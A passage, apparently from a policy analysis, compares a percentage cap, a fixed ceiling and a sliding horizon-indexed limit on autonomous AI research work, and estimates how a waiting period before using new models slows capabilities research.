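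If the danger of each unit grows in proportion to the horizon, the total danger from autonomous work grows 144-fold over the two years under the percentage cap, 16-fold under the fixed ceiling, and not at all under the sliding limit. If the horizon were underestimated fourfold, the sliding limit would allow 75 units in year 2 instead of 19, which is still a quarter of what the fixed ceiling allows and 1/36 of what the cap allows. Poor measurement is therefore a weaker argument against indexing than it first appears, provided the error doesn't keep growing as the models improve.

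The sliding limit does much worse at controlling the speed of research. It restricts only autonomous work, and people working with AI do almost all of the research in year 2, so the developer's total still reaches about 8,119 units a month, nearly seven times the original 1,200. The waiting period also covers people working with AI. If the developer finishes one new model a year, a 60-day wait keeps that model out of capabilities research for about a sixth of the year, during which the developer's researchers use the 16-hour model instead of the 64-hour one. A 14-day wait would keep the new model out for 4% of the year.
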